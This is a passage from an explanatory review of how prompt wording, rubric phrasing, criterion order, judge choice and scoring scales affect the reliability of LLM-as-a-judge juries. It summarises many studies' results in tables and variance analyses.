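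In the study, models and people also tended to agree more closely when both had the same prompt. A jury's agreement with human ratings can therefore fall because someone reworded the jury's prompt without changing the annotators' instructions, which complicates the use of those ratings as a standard.

### Whether the format or the judge matters more

Teams that build a jury choose a judging format and a set of models as well as a prompt. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) compared these choices in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*. They asked 15 people and 15 language models to write prompts for judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query. Each followed the same guidelines and wrote one prompt for each of three formats: a yes-or-no verdict, a grade from 0 to 3, and a choice between two passages. Of the 90 prompts, 72 were usable.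 Three judges ran them on two collections with official human ratings. The first two columns of results below show agreement with those ratings, measured by kappa, and the last shows the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the right passage in both orders.

| Judge | Prompts written by | Yes or no | 0 to 3 | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Models | 0.434 | 0.215 | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o | People | 0.270 | 0.215 | 57.8% |
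| Llama 3.2 3B | Models | 0.303 | 0.033 | 43.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | People | 0.167 | 0.102 | 33.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Models | 0.405 | 0.008 | 57.4% |
| Mistral 7B | People | 0.243 | 0.004 | 44.2% |

With the model-written prompts, format mattered far more than wording. Mistral's kappa fell from 0.405 to 0.008 when the format changed from yes-or-no to grades, while its yes-or-no kappa had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 across prompts. Part of that fall is probably an artefact of the statistic, since ordinary kappa treats grades of 2 and 3 as a complete disagreement.

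The human-written prompts are evidence against this view. On pairs, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's results was about 0.37 with these prompts and less than 0.03 with the model-written ones. If about a third of the human-written prompts had failed completely and the rest had matched the model-written ones, the average and spread would have been close to those Arabzadeh and Clarke report. The large spread may therefore come from a few broken prompts rather than a general sensitivity to phrasing. A team that writes only one prompt could still write a broken one.

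The variances that Arabzadeh and Clarke report are between 0.001 and 0.005 for grades from 0 to 3 and mostly much higher for the other two formats, so the figures don't support their description of grading as the format most sensitive to the prompt. For the two small judges, the low variances are not evidence of stability, because agreement close to zero leaves little room for a prompt to lower it.

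Replacing the judge can also have a large effect. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge model. On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges, accuracy ranged from 46.3% for Qwen3-1.7B, which is below chance, to 90.0% for GLM-5.1. But many replacements made little difference. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, and on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, Qwen3-32B did slightly worse than the 1.7B version (76.9% against 77.9%).

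The gap was also large in a benchmark for financial agents. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TraderBench*, had three judges score the same answers from GPT-5.2:

| Judge | Knowledge retrieval | Analytical reasoning | Options trading | Crypto trading | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.2 | 81.7 | 58.8 | 47.1 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.6 | 87.3 | 62.1 | 47.4 | 61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4 | 68.3 | 55.7 | 47.4 | 55.2 |
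| Range | 28.8 | 19.0 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 11.3 |

Crypto trading serves as a control because its score depends on simulated trading results, not a judge. In knowledge retrieval, where agents look up financial facts, the judges were nearly 29 points apart. Almost all of that gap comes from Gemini's leniency, as the other two judges differed by only 1.2 points. Knowledge retrieval has just 18 tasks, so a few generous verdicts could account for much of the gap. Still, the overall range of 11.3 points is large compared with the 2.4 points separating the top three models on the leaderboard. Yuan and colleagues rescored only GPT-5.2, so they can't tell whether another judge would reorder the models or just raise or lower all their scores.

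Neither study shows that the judge matters more than the wording. Yang and colleagues used one main prompt and tried others only in a limited check, in which stronger judges were more stable across prompts. Yuan and colleagues did not report any rewording. Comparing their gaps with the effect of wording in another study would not settle the question, because the tasks, judges and measures also differ.

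### Splitting the variance in one experiment

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to vary wording, judge and repetition together. Every judge would grade every answer under every wording, several times. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* sets out how to analyse such an experiment. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + answer + wording + judge + (answer × wording) + (answer × judge) + (wording × judge) + (answer × wording × judge) + noise

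The "wording" term covers a prompt that makes all judges stricter with all answers. The "wording × judge" term covers a prompt that makes one judge stricter but doesn't affect another, or makes it more lenient. The analysis estimates how much of the variance each term contributes. Without the repeated runs, it could not separate the last interaction from noise. In Yagubyan's repeated trials, noise made up 44.7% of the variance in the judges' scores.

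Several studies cover part of this design. JudgeSense varied all three factors but did not split the variance among them. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) did, using more than a million scores from four judges and nine prompting strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or translating the instructions. The judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance, the strategy for 1.2%, and the interaction between them for another 5.6%. The 1.2% seems to favour the view that prompts matter little, but it leaves out the interaction, which is most of the prompt's effect. For example, translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score from Gemma 3 by 0.83 points out of 5 and lowered the score from Aya Expanse by 0.32. These strategies differ from one another much more than paraphrases do, and the experiment did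 not repeat identical prompts to measure noise.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) also found that the effect of a prompt depends on the models involved. Replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered one judge's agreement with the correct verdicts by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points, far more than the variation between repeat runs. With another judge and another model under test, the effect differed in size and, on hard queries, in direction.

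A small share for the prompt can also matter more in a jury than for a single judge. If the judges' differences are independent, averaging J judges divides the judge's share by J but doesn't reduce the effect of a shared prompt. With the figures from Mehrabi and colleagues, eight judges would reduce the judge's share from 8.7% to about 1.1%, slightly less than the 1.2% for the strategy.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested every combination of 141 items from the safety benchmark AILuminate, five wordings, three judges and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each. This took 50,760 calls and cost about $12. In the April version of the paper, disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for the most variance, 43.9%, while wording and temperature contributed less than 5% each. In a later version,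 the judge's general strictness accounted for 43.8%, disagreement about particular items for 16.7%, the interaction of wording and judge for 12.4%, and wording alone for less than 0.5%.

The two versions probably differ because the first breaks down the variance of single verdicts, while the second breaks down the variance of the final score. Disagreements about particular items largely cancel out over 141 items, but a judge's general strictness does not. *CyclicJudge* (2026) shows the same contrast on MT-Bench, where the questions were the largest source of variance in single scores, while the judges' strictness accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark score.

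For this task, the sceptics are largely right. A rewording that made every judge stricter would show up in the share for wording alone, which is tiny. The judge's share, 43.8%, would still be larger after averaging over 80 judges. But Messing deliberately kept the rewordings similar and calls the estimates for wording a lower bound. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", so the judges had little to disagree about on most items. Three judges are also too few to measure the variation between judges precisely. In the simulated example in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, an estimate of 0.077 from three models had a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

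Wording mattered more in Messing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes on pairs of answers. Messing calculated how many rating points a developer could gain by entering 27 versions of a model and publishing only the best score. If one judge with one wording of the prompt replaced the human voters, the expected gain was 56 points. Using five wordings lowered it to 46, and so did using three judges with one wording. Using three judges and five wordings lowered it to 32.

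The result also depends on which prompts count as rewordings of each other. In a separate test on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Messing excluded a fifth prompt because it did not tell the model to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to the prompt to 70%.

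## The view that the prompt defines what is measured

Calling a changed verdict an error assumes that a correct verdict exists independently of the prompt. That is true when a judge marks arithmetic, but when it rates the quality of an essay or the safety of an agent's behaviour, the rubric defines what "quality" or "safe" means. On this view, a new rubric changes what is measured, so the old and new verdicts may both be correct even when they differ.

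*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) used persuasive school essays that people had scored under two rubrics. One has raters give a single overall score and ignore errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar. The other includes a separate score for conventions, which covers those errors. A well-argued essay full of spelling mistakes should do well under the first rubric and lose marks under the second, whoever does the marking.

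The same applies to a trust score. If a company adopts a stricter rubric and an agent's score falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the agent may be no worse and the judges may have made no mistake. The two scores measure different things, even if a dashboard labels both "safety".

Taken to the extreme, though, the argument would make error impossible, because every rewording would define its own quantity. "Rate the coherence" and "score the coherence" would be two different measurements, which hardly anyone believes. People who hold this view therefore need a way to decide which rewrites change the meaning, a question that *How many prompts, models, and runs?* also addresses. They also need a stricter test of a judge than stability. A good judge keeps its verdict when a rewrite preserves the meaning and changes it when the rewrite changes the correct verdict.

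### Testing a judge in both directions

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran this test in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* on judges that read a safety policy and a record of an agent's actions, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". They argue that the policy "defines the correct verdict itself", so a judge that never changed its verdict would fail.

For the first half of the test, a language model rewrote the policy without changing its content. It rearranged the syntax, replaced phrases with others of equal force ("must not" became "is prohibited from") or moved the exceptions to the front. All three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved six features of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and the level of risk it allows. For the second half, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. For instance, "any violation" became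 "clear and significant violations".

| Judge | Verdicts changed by rewrites with the same meaning, above the repeat baseline | Verdicts changed by moving from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed when the policy became lenient, 515 went from unsafe to safe. Rewrites that kept the meaning had no apparent effect on GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the test.

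Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real changes of policy and cannot tell them apart. Even for Gemini, the worst case, a real change of policy flipped more than four times as many verdicts as a cosmetic one. They also classify 18% to 43% of all flips as unreasonable, meaning that the case was clear-cut and the rewrite didn't change the prompt's meaning. But this count includes ordinary noise, since 31% of GPT-5.6-sol's flips fall in that class although the rewrites caused no excess flips for that judge.

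There is still a real failure here. Moving the exceptions to the front changed 6.4% to 9.1% of verdicts above the baseline for three of the judges, and rearranging the syntax changed 10.4% for Gemini. One objection is that an exception at the top of a policy looks more important, and Weng and colleagues concede that the move may change which duty stands out. Even with three annotators and a checklist, then, it is hard to establish that two prompts mean the same thing.

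The near-perfect direction of the changes in the second test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that became more lenient about everything would pass even if it changed the wrong verdicts. The cases came from a benchmark whose human labellers had judged each one by both a strict and a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues drew half of their main sample from cases where those two labels differ. If the 200 cases in this test had the same balance, the human labellers would have changed about half of their verdicts, while DeepSeek changed 70.5% and Claude Haiku 32.0%. The comparison is rough because the labellers used their own standards rather than these two policies, but it suggests that some judges overreact to a change of standard and others underreact.

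*A Judge Should Know What Changed* applies the same two-sided test to the text that the judge reads, with the rubric held fixed. The judges decided whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the style or word order, while others changed the claim, for example from "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins". Human annotators decided which edits should alter the verdict. On average, the seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. A team that measured only stability would therefore have rated these judges highly. They did worst when hedges were removed, changing the verdict in 21.0% of cases. The researchers set each judge's cut-off to keep stability above 90%, and a looser cut-off would have caught more of the real changes but also produced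 more false alarms.

### The order and grouping of criteria

A rubric's emphasis can also change while its criteria stay the same. The writer may list accuracy first or last, or ask for all the scores at once or one at a time.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, tested how prompts affect the judgments of about a dozen models. According to Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, the average score for clarity was about 3.5% lower when the judge scored it last than when it came earlier. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, and 4 when it scored other criteria at the same time. When judges compared two answers labelled (A) and (B), telling them to avoid position bias made them favour the second answer more, by over five percentage points. These results are useful warnings, but Padolsey gives no sample sizes or repeat baselines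 for them, and the drop from 5 to 4 is a single case.

A larger experiment supports the finding about order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open-weight judges rate stories on six criteria and news summaries on four. They rotated the list of criteria so that each one appeared in every position equally often. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's score depended significantly on its position; chance alone would produce about three such results. The gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions averaged about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and the largest gap was 0.80.

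The prompt asked for a separate score on each criterion and gave none of them extra weight, so the order of the criteria didn't change what was to be measured. Even someone who thinks that the prompt defines the measurement should count any effect of the order on the scores as error. A likely cause is that a language model writes its scores one after another, and each can depend on the ones before it. In six of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, averaging over several orders gave better agreement with human ratings than repeating a single order the same number of times. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones.

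If the scores in a list influence each other, a separate call for each criterion should help. Huynh and colleagues tested this with two older judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They measured agreement with human ratings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of scores put every pair in the same order and about 0 if the sets are unrelated.

When the judges answered a list of yes-or-no questions about whether a reply followed its instructions, putting each question in a separate call raised tau from 0.167 to 0.464 for GPT-4o and from 0.166 to 0.445 for Llama. With all the questions in one call, the judges leaned heavily towards "yes". On essays the benefit was smaller and depended on the judge. Separate calls were significantly better for Llama on 11 of 13 criteria and never significantly worse. For GPT-4o they were better on six and worse on four.

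Neither format is neutral. Showing a judge all the criteria may help it tell them apart, but showing it only one prevents a bad impression of the spelling from lowering its score for the ideas. A team should consistently use the format that matches how its human raters worked, because scores from the two formats are not interchangeable.

### Asking for a harsh judge

In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton describes a small experiment at the University of Idaho. Four models had labelled the sentiment of 400 texts and explained their labels. One judge, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, rated the explanations on nine criteria, each with its own prompt and descriptions of five score levels. Nearly all the scores were high. Overton then added three lines, telling the judge to act as "an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator", reminding it to respond as a harsh critic, and asking it to check at the end that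 it had been harsh but fair.

The averages fell, though unevenly. Relevance stayed at 5.00 for three of the models and dropped to 4.99 for the fourth. Coherence fell by about 0.4 to 0.5 points for three models and by 1.23 for GPT-OSS, which was also one of the models under test. Averaging the nine criteria gives the following overall scores:

| Model under test | Original prompt | Harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|
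| Phi 4 | 4.55 | 4.39 |
| GPT-OSS | 4.55 | 4.30 |
| Command A | 4.53 | 4.39 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.52 | 4.34 |

The four models were practically tied under the original prompt, but GPT-OSS came last under the harsh one, entirely because of the coherence criterion. Without that criterion, it would have stayed second.

Overton takes the wider spread of scores as a sign that the harsh judge draws sharper distinctions. The judge may be catching real flaws that it overlooked under the polite prompt, but it could also be finding fault more or less at random. Nobody had rated the explanations by hand, so the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also has no repeat baseline and uses only one judge.

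Whether the harsh scores are a different measurement or a worse one depends on the scale. If a prompt only asks for a score from 1 to 5, "be harsh" is a fair instruction about where to set the standard. But Overton's scale had a description for each level. The top level for coherence required every sentence to build seamlessly on the one before, and an explanation either fits that description or doesn't. Asking for harshness shouldn't change the answer much, unless the judge had been applying the description too generously. The example therefore shows that three lines can change a score, and even a ranking, but not which version a trust score should use.

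### What happens when the criterion is reversed

If the rubric defines the measurement, reversing a criterion should reverse the verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with clinician-written criteria for grading each reply. For each of 1,000 conversations, they had a small model reverse the meaning of one criterion, and they checked the results by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then graded the same replies under the original and the reversed criterion. Its verdict flipped as it should have in 16.8% of cases for replies written by Gemma and 32.2% for those written by LLaMA.

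These rates seem to show a judge that ignores the rubric, but the details point to something else:

| Verdicts under the original and reversed criteria | Gemma's replies | LLaMA's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Both "met" | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Both "not met" | 82.4% | 64.7% |

In almost every failure, the judge decided that the reply met neither version, which is sometimes correct. For example, a reply that never mentions doctors meets neither "advises the patient to see a doctor today" nor its reversal, "advises the patient not to see a doctor today". The only certain errors are the few per cent of cases where the judge marked both versions as met. The true failure rate lies between that figure and the 67.8% to 83.2% that Bagaria and colleagues report, depending on how many of the reversed criteria were strict negations, where every reply must meet one version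 or the other.

A companion test weakens this defence. The researchers kept the criterion fixed and had a model write one reply to satisfy it and another to violate it. The judge told the two apart correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs and got them the wrong way round in 17.8%. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give 25% for each. So this judge is not much better than chance on such pairs, and its insensitivity to reversed criteria may reflect general weakness. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is a small, old model, and the results of Weng and colleagues suggest that stronger judges do respond when a policy changes.

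Bagaria and colleagues also showed that the rubric alone can predict the verdict. They trained a classifier on the text of the criteria without showing it the replies. Its balanced accuracy, which gives both verdicts equal weight and would be 50% for guessing, was between 80% and 88%. Criteria that the judge marked as not met were longer on average, and they used the words "fail", "pass" and "not" much more often and "should" somewhat more often. The word "justification" also strongly predicted failure, while affirmative verbs that describe what a good reply contains predicted success.

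The researchers call such patterns rubric artifacts and suggest that a verdict may partly depend on the criterion's phrasing. But an innocent explanation would produce much the same pattern. Demanding criteria tend to be longer and to ask for justification, and replies ought to fail them more often. If a criterion describes a fault, such as failing to mention an emergency number, then a reply without the fault doesn't meet the criterion, so the word "fail" predicts "not met" because of what the criterion means. Isolating the effect of the wording would require phrasing the same requirement both ways and comparing the verdicts.

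Negative phrasing is still a known hazard. HealthBench has a criterion that a reply meets only if it asks no follow-up questions. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports that two judges from different companies marked a reply consisting only of follow-up questions as meeting it. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the reply failed the criterion, then returned "true". In a jury, these two judges would have agreed on the wrong verdict. The remedy is to phrase the criterion positively or use an answer format that makes clear what "true" means.

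### Examples, context and complexity

Huynh and colleagues then asked which edits bring a judge's scores closer to those of human raters. They changed only the judge's rubric and left the human raters' version as it was. In the most heavily edited version, the judge scored each criterion in a separate call, with three sample answers (one good, one middling and one poor) and, where available, background on how the human scoring worked.

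The study's best-known comparison is the rise in GPT-4o's tau on word choice from 0.439 to 0.554. The rise combines two changes, because the lower score comes from a prompt with all the criteria in one call. Splitting the criteria into separate calls adds 0.013, and including examples and context adds 0.102. The table below shows only the second change, starting from separate calls.

| Task and criterion | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
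|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays, word choice | 0.452 → 0.554 | 0.547 → 0.507 |
| Persuasive essays, conventions | 0.362 → 0.472 | 0.491 → 0.487 |
| Essays on a set text, content | 0.610 → 0.676 | 0.680 → 0.694 |
| Following instructions | 0.464 → 0.471 | 0.445 → 0.426 |

For GPT-4o, examples and context significantly improved agreement on all 13 essay criteria, by between 0.012 and 0.110. For Llama, the same text significantly improved two criteria and significantly worsened three. A jury whose members all read one prompt can't avoid this conflict, since an edit that helps one judge may harm the one beside it. (Verga and colleagues had the same experience when they tuned a prompt for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 got worse.)

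More scored samples did not always help. The overall essay rubrics came with 10 to 18 of them. When the researchers cut these to three, GPT-4o's tau fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on one task and rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on another. Only the first task's samples included explanations of their scores, so the explanations may matter more than the number of samples.

The evidence on complexity is weaker. Huynh and colleagues found that a judge agreed less with people when its overall rubric was long and intricate (0.437) than judges did with simpler ones (0.695 and 0.629). But the rubrics belonged to different essay tasks, with different pupils and raters, and the researchers did not simplify a rubric while keeping everything else the same. Splitting a complex rubric into simple parts did not improve agreement. With separate calls, both judges agreed less with people on the yes-or-no questions about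 instructions than on one overall score for the same replies.

### Whether a clearer rubric brings a jury closer to people

Human ratings were needed to show whether any of these edits worked. Using the jury's own disagreements would be much cheaper. If five judges split over a clause, the clause is probably ambiguous, and clarifying it should make the judges more consistent and perhaps more accurate.

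Han and Kim tested this idea with a jury of five: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used three datasets with existing human ratings. SummEval contains news summaries that experts rated from 1 to 5, the HealthBench data contains medical replies with doctors' verdicts, and USR Topical-Chat contains replies in conversations about set topics. They worked in five steps:

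1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into separate clauses. HealthBench's 34 criteria stayed as they were. The total was 75 clauses.
2. The judges gave a pass or fail on every clause for a fifth of the items.
3. For each clause, the researchers calculated how often the ten possible pairs of judges disagreed. They selected the most contested clauses, up to five per rubric and never more than half.
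4. The editor rewrote each selected clause after reading the items that had split the judges, along with the judges' reasons. Where possible, the new clause came with examples that all five judges had passed or failed.
5. The jury graded the remaining items under the old and new rubrics.

Human ratings were used only in the final comparison. The most valuable feature of the design is its control. The same editor, with the same instructions, rewrote the 23 selected clauses in one version and 23 clauses drawn at random from the rest in the other. Any edit that adds detail or examples might increase agreement, and the control shows how much of the gain comes from choosing the contested clauses.

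The table gives the changes with their 95% intervals. Agreement between judges is measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's tau for SummEval, by a rank correlation for USR, and by macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights both verdicts equally, for HealthBench.

| Dataset | Between judges, against the original rubric | With people, against the original rubric | Between judges, against the control |
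|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |

Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05, and they corrected for making nine comparisons. Only the two increases on SummEval met these criteria. Clarifying the contested clauses there raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while clarifying random ones gave 0.572. Disagreement was therefore a good guide to which clauses the judges read differently. But the jury's agreement with the experts did not detectably change. The interval includes a small gain and a slightly larger loss, and an improvement of much more than 0.02 is unlikely.

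The null result on HealthBench is weak evidence either way. The five edited criteria applied to only 120 of the 799 graded items. If alpha had risen on those items by as much as it did on SummEval, the overall change would have been about 0.01, far too small for this test to detect. The five new clauses also had no examples. On USR, the judges already agreed well on several of the qualities, so agreement had less room to improve.

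The increase on SummEval probably did not come mainly from the choice of judges, although the editor and three of the five judges are Claude models and may read a Claude-written clause in the same way. Average weighted kappa rose from 0.707 to 0.757 among the Claude judges and by more, from 0.578 to 0.654, among the three small judges from different companies. (Claude Haiku belongs to both groups.) Not every judge became steadier, since the two larger Claude models changed their scores more often on reruns under the new rubric.

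More worryingly, on all three datasets the jury agreed slightly less with people after the editor had clarified the contested clauses than after it had clarified random ones as a control. The differences were 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012, and each interval includes zero, though the first only just does. This suggests but does not establish that the edits that most increase consensus are not the ones that bring a jury closer to people.

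The apparent effect of clarification depends partly on the baseline. Presenting the SummEval rubric as a list of clauses lowered tau from 0.501 to 0.480. Clarifying contested clauses in that list raised tau to 0.494, and clarifying random ones raised it to 0.516. The clarification may therefore have helped a little and only made up for the damage done by the list, but these differences are also within the range of chance.

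Han and Kim also tried simpler methods. Asking the editor to rewrite the whole rubric once, with no information about disagreements, changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every dataset. On HealthBench, the official grading prompt was less accurate than the plain criteria (0.619 against 0.681), even though it requires the judge to explain its verdict first.

### How a jury settles on the wrong reading

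An invented example shows how agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Under the rubric, a summary "should cover the important points". Three judges take this to mean the main event, as did the experts who rated the summaries, and two judges take it to mean every major fact. The two readings lead to different verdicts on 40 of the 100 summaries, and everyone applies their own reading perfectly.

| Rubric | Average agreement between two judges | Majority verdict matches the experts |
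|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 76% | 100% |
| Clarified to "the main event" | 100% | 100% |
| Clarified to "every major fact" | 100% | 60% |

The first figure is an average over the ten pairs of judges. Four pairs share a reading and agree on all 100 summaries, and the other six agree on 60, which gives (4 × 100 + 6 × 60) / 10 = 76. Either clarification leads to perfect agreement, and the judges' verdicts don't show which one is right, so an editor that sees only those verdicts has to guess. If it guesses wrong, a jury whose majority had been right becomes unanimously wrong. A trust score built on the new verdicts would look more reliable, because the judges no longer disagree.

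A few human labels may be enough to show which reading was intended. Labels on the 60 summaries where the readings agree cannot distinguish between them, so the experts need to label only some of the contested 40. If an expert's label on a contested summary follows the intended reading 80% of the time, the majority of 11 such labels will follow it about 99% of the time. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find the ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels, or the instructions given to the human raters, to decide what those clauses should mean.

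The labels can settle the matter only if the annotators agree on a reading. In the instruction-following data of Huynh and colleagues, GPT-4o's tau with the average human score was 0.792 where all three annotators gave the same score, 0.559 where two did, and 0.220 where all three differed. If the annotators disagree about what a clause means, someone has to decide what the score is for, and they can't determine that by measuring more.

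*PReMISE* (2026) offers some evidence that human data helps. It describes a method for building, checking and repairing rubrics using people's preferences between answers. Selecting criteria by how well they matched those preferences raised the judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. Another repair reduced the rate at which answers could fool the judge from 46.4% to 36.0%, but it also lowered alpha, which measures agreement, from 0.531 to 0.519. Tuning the rubric for agreement alone would therefore have ruled out this repair.

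Searching for disagreement also misses any clause that all the judges misread in the same way. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters on two benchmarks in Indian languages. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with each other as much as the human raters did, but they agreed with the raters only 58% to 66% as much as the raters agreed with each other. Most of that gap disappeared on the one rubric with a verifiable answer, where there is less to interpret.

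Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar pattern when they gave several judges identical criteria for seven sets of essays, dialogues and other answers rated on ordered scales. On all seven, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. For learners' essays, weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels. On six of the seven sets, every language model gave lower ratings on average than the people had. Correlated errors or noisy labels could explain some of this, but Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that human raters may also follow conventions that the written criteria leave out. The people had worked from each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges read a new version of the rubric, so some of the gap may come from the different instructions rather than from differences between people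 and models.

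## How the scoring scale changes agreement and discrimination

The rubric also sets the scale, and a coarser scale raises agreement simply by leaving judges less room to disagree. If one judge would give an answer 4 out of 5 and another would give it 5, they agree when the only options are pass and fail. In JudgeSense, merging the five coherence ratings into two groups removed more than half of the loss caused by rewording. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, judges using a five-point scale gave the same score 59% of the time but came within one point of each other 92% of the time.

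Scales with fewer levels discriminate less between answers because they produce more ties. If a judge spreads its scores evenly, two randomly chosen answers tie 50% of the time on a two-level scale, 20% on five levels and 10% on ten. But extra levels help only if the judge uses them to mark real differences in quality.

### Levels that judges leave unused

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini graded 2,284 of its own answers on thirteen numeric scales. On the 0 to 5 scale, it gave 78.9% of them the top mark, so at least 62% of all pairs of answers tied (0.789²). Part of this ceiling effect is legitimate, because many of the answers were correct solutions to mathematics problems. But the average was 97.4 out of 100 even on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher.

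Other judges avoid both ends of the scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 judges with human markers on essays from Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Noise in the human marks probably exaggerates these gaps, since some essays reach the top fifth partly because their markers were generous. The gap is wider at the top because 11 of the 12 judges were stricter than people overall. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that judges compressed the scale on learners' essays.

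The most extreme case comes from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), in which models marked answers to the Thai bar exam on a scale with half-points. On the 15 essays that several graders marked, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only scores of 3.5 or 7.5, in effect a fail or a pass. Its written legal analyses were coherent, so the problem was in how it turned them into scores.

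When a jury averages its scores, judges who spread their scores more widely also have more influence on the ranking. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had models grade solutions to research-level mathematics from 1 to 10. The GPT-OSS judges used most of the range, while the Qwen3 judges gave mostly scores near 10. Suppose one judge gives two solutions 9.8 and 9.6, and another gives them 4 and 6. The averages are 6.9 and 7.8, so the jury's ranking matches the second judge's.

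The same study tried two other prompt templates with the GPT-OSS judges and averaged 64 calls for each solution. The new templates moved the scores up or down but barely changed the ranking, with rank correlations above 0.9.

Some researchers respond by offering fewer levels. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) uses a scale of 0, 1 and 2, citing a finding from ELITR-Bench that GPT-4's scores from 1 to 10 separated only about three levels of quality as judged by people (scores of 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10). Others tell the judge to use more of the scale. A prompt in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) asks for the full range from 0 to 10 and reserves scores of 9 or more for truly exceptional responses. This will spread the scores out, but if most of the answers are excellent, some of the differences in score won't reflect differences in quality.

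### How the graded response model works

A low score can come from a weak answer or a strict prompt. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separated the two with a method from exam research, where it distinguishes a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Answers take the place of pupils, and versions of the prompt take the place of questions. In this *graded response model*, the probability that prompt p gives answer j a score of at least k is

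P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

Here θ_j is the answer's *latent quality*, which nobody observes directly. The threshold β_pk is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of scoring k or more. The *discrimination parameter* α_p sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. If α_p is 2, an answer one unit above the threshold has an 88% chance of scoring k or more.

The formula follows from assuming that each score starts as a continuous impression, equal to the answer's quality plus a random error. The error follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, and its spread is proportional to 1/α. The score is at least k if the impression exceeds the kth threshold, and the formula gives the probability of this happening. The probability of scoring exactly k is the probability of scoring at least k minus the probability of scoring at least k + 1.

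Choi and colleagues fit the model to one judge at a time. Each version of the prompt has its own discrimination (α) and thresholds, but an answer's quality is the same across all versions. Doubling every quality and threshold while halving α would leave the model's predictions unchanged, so they fix the units by assuming that quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

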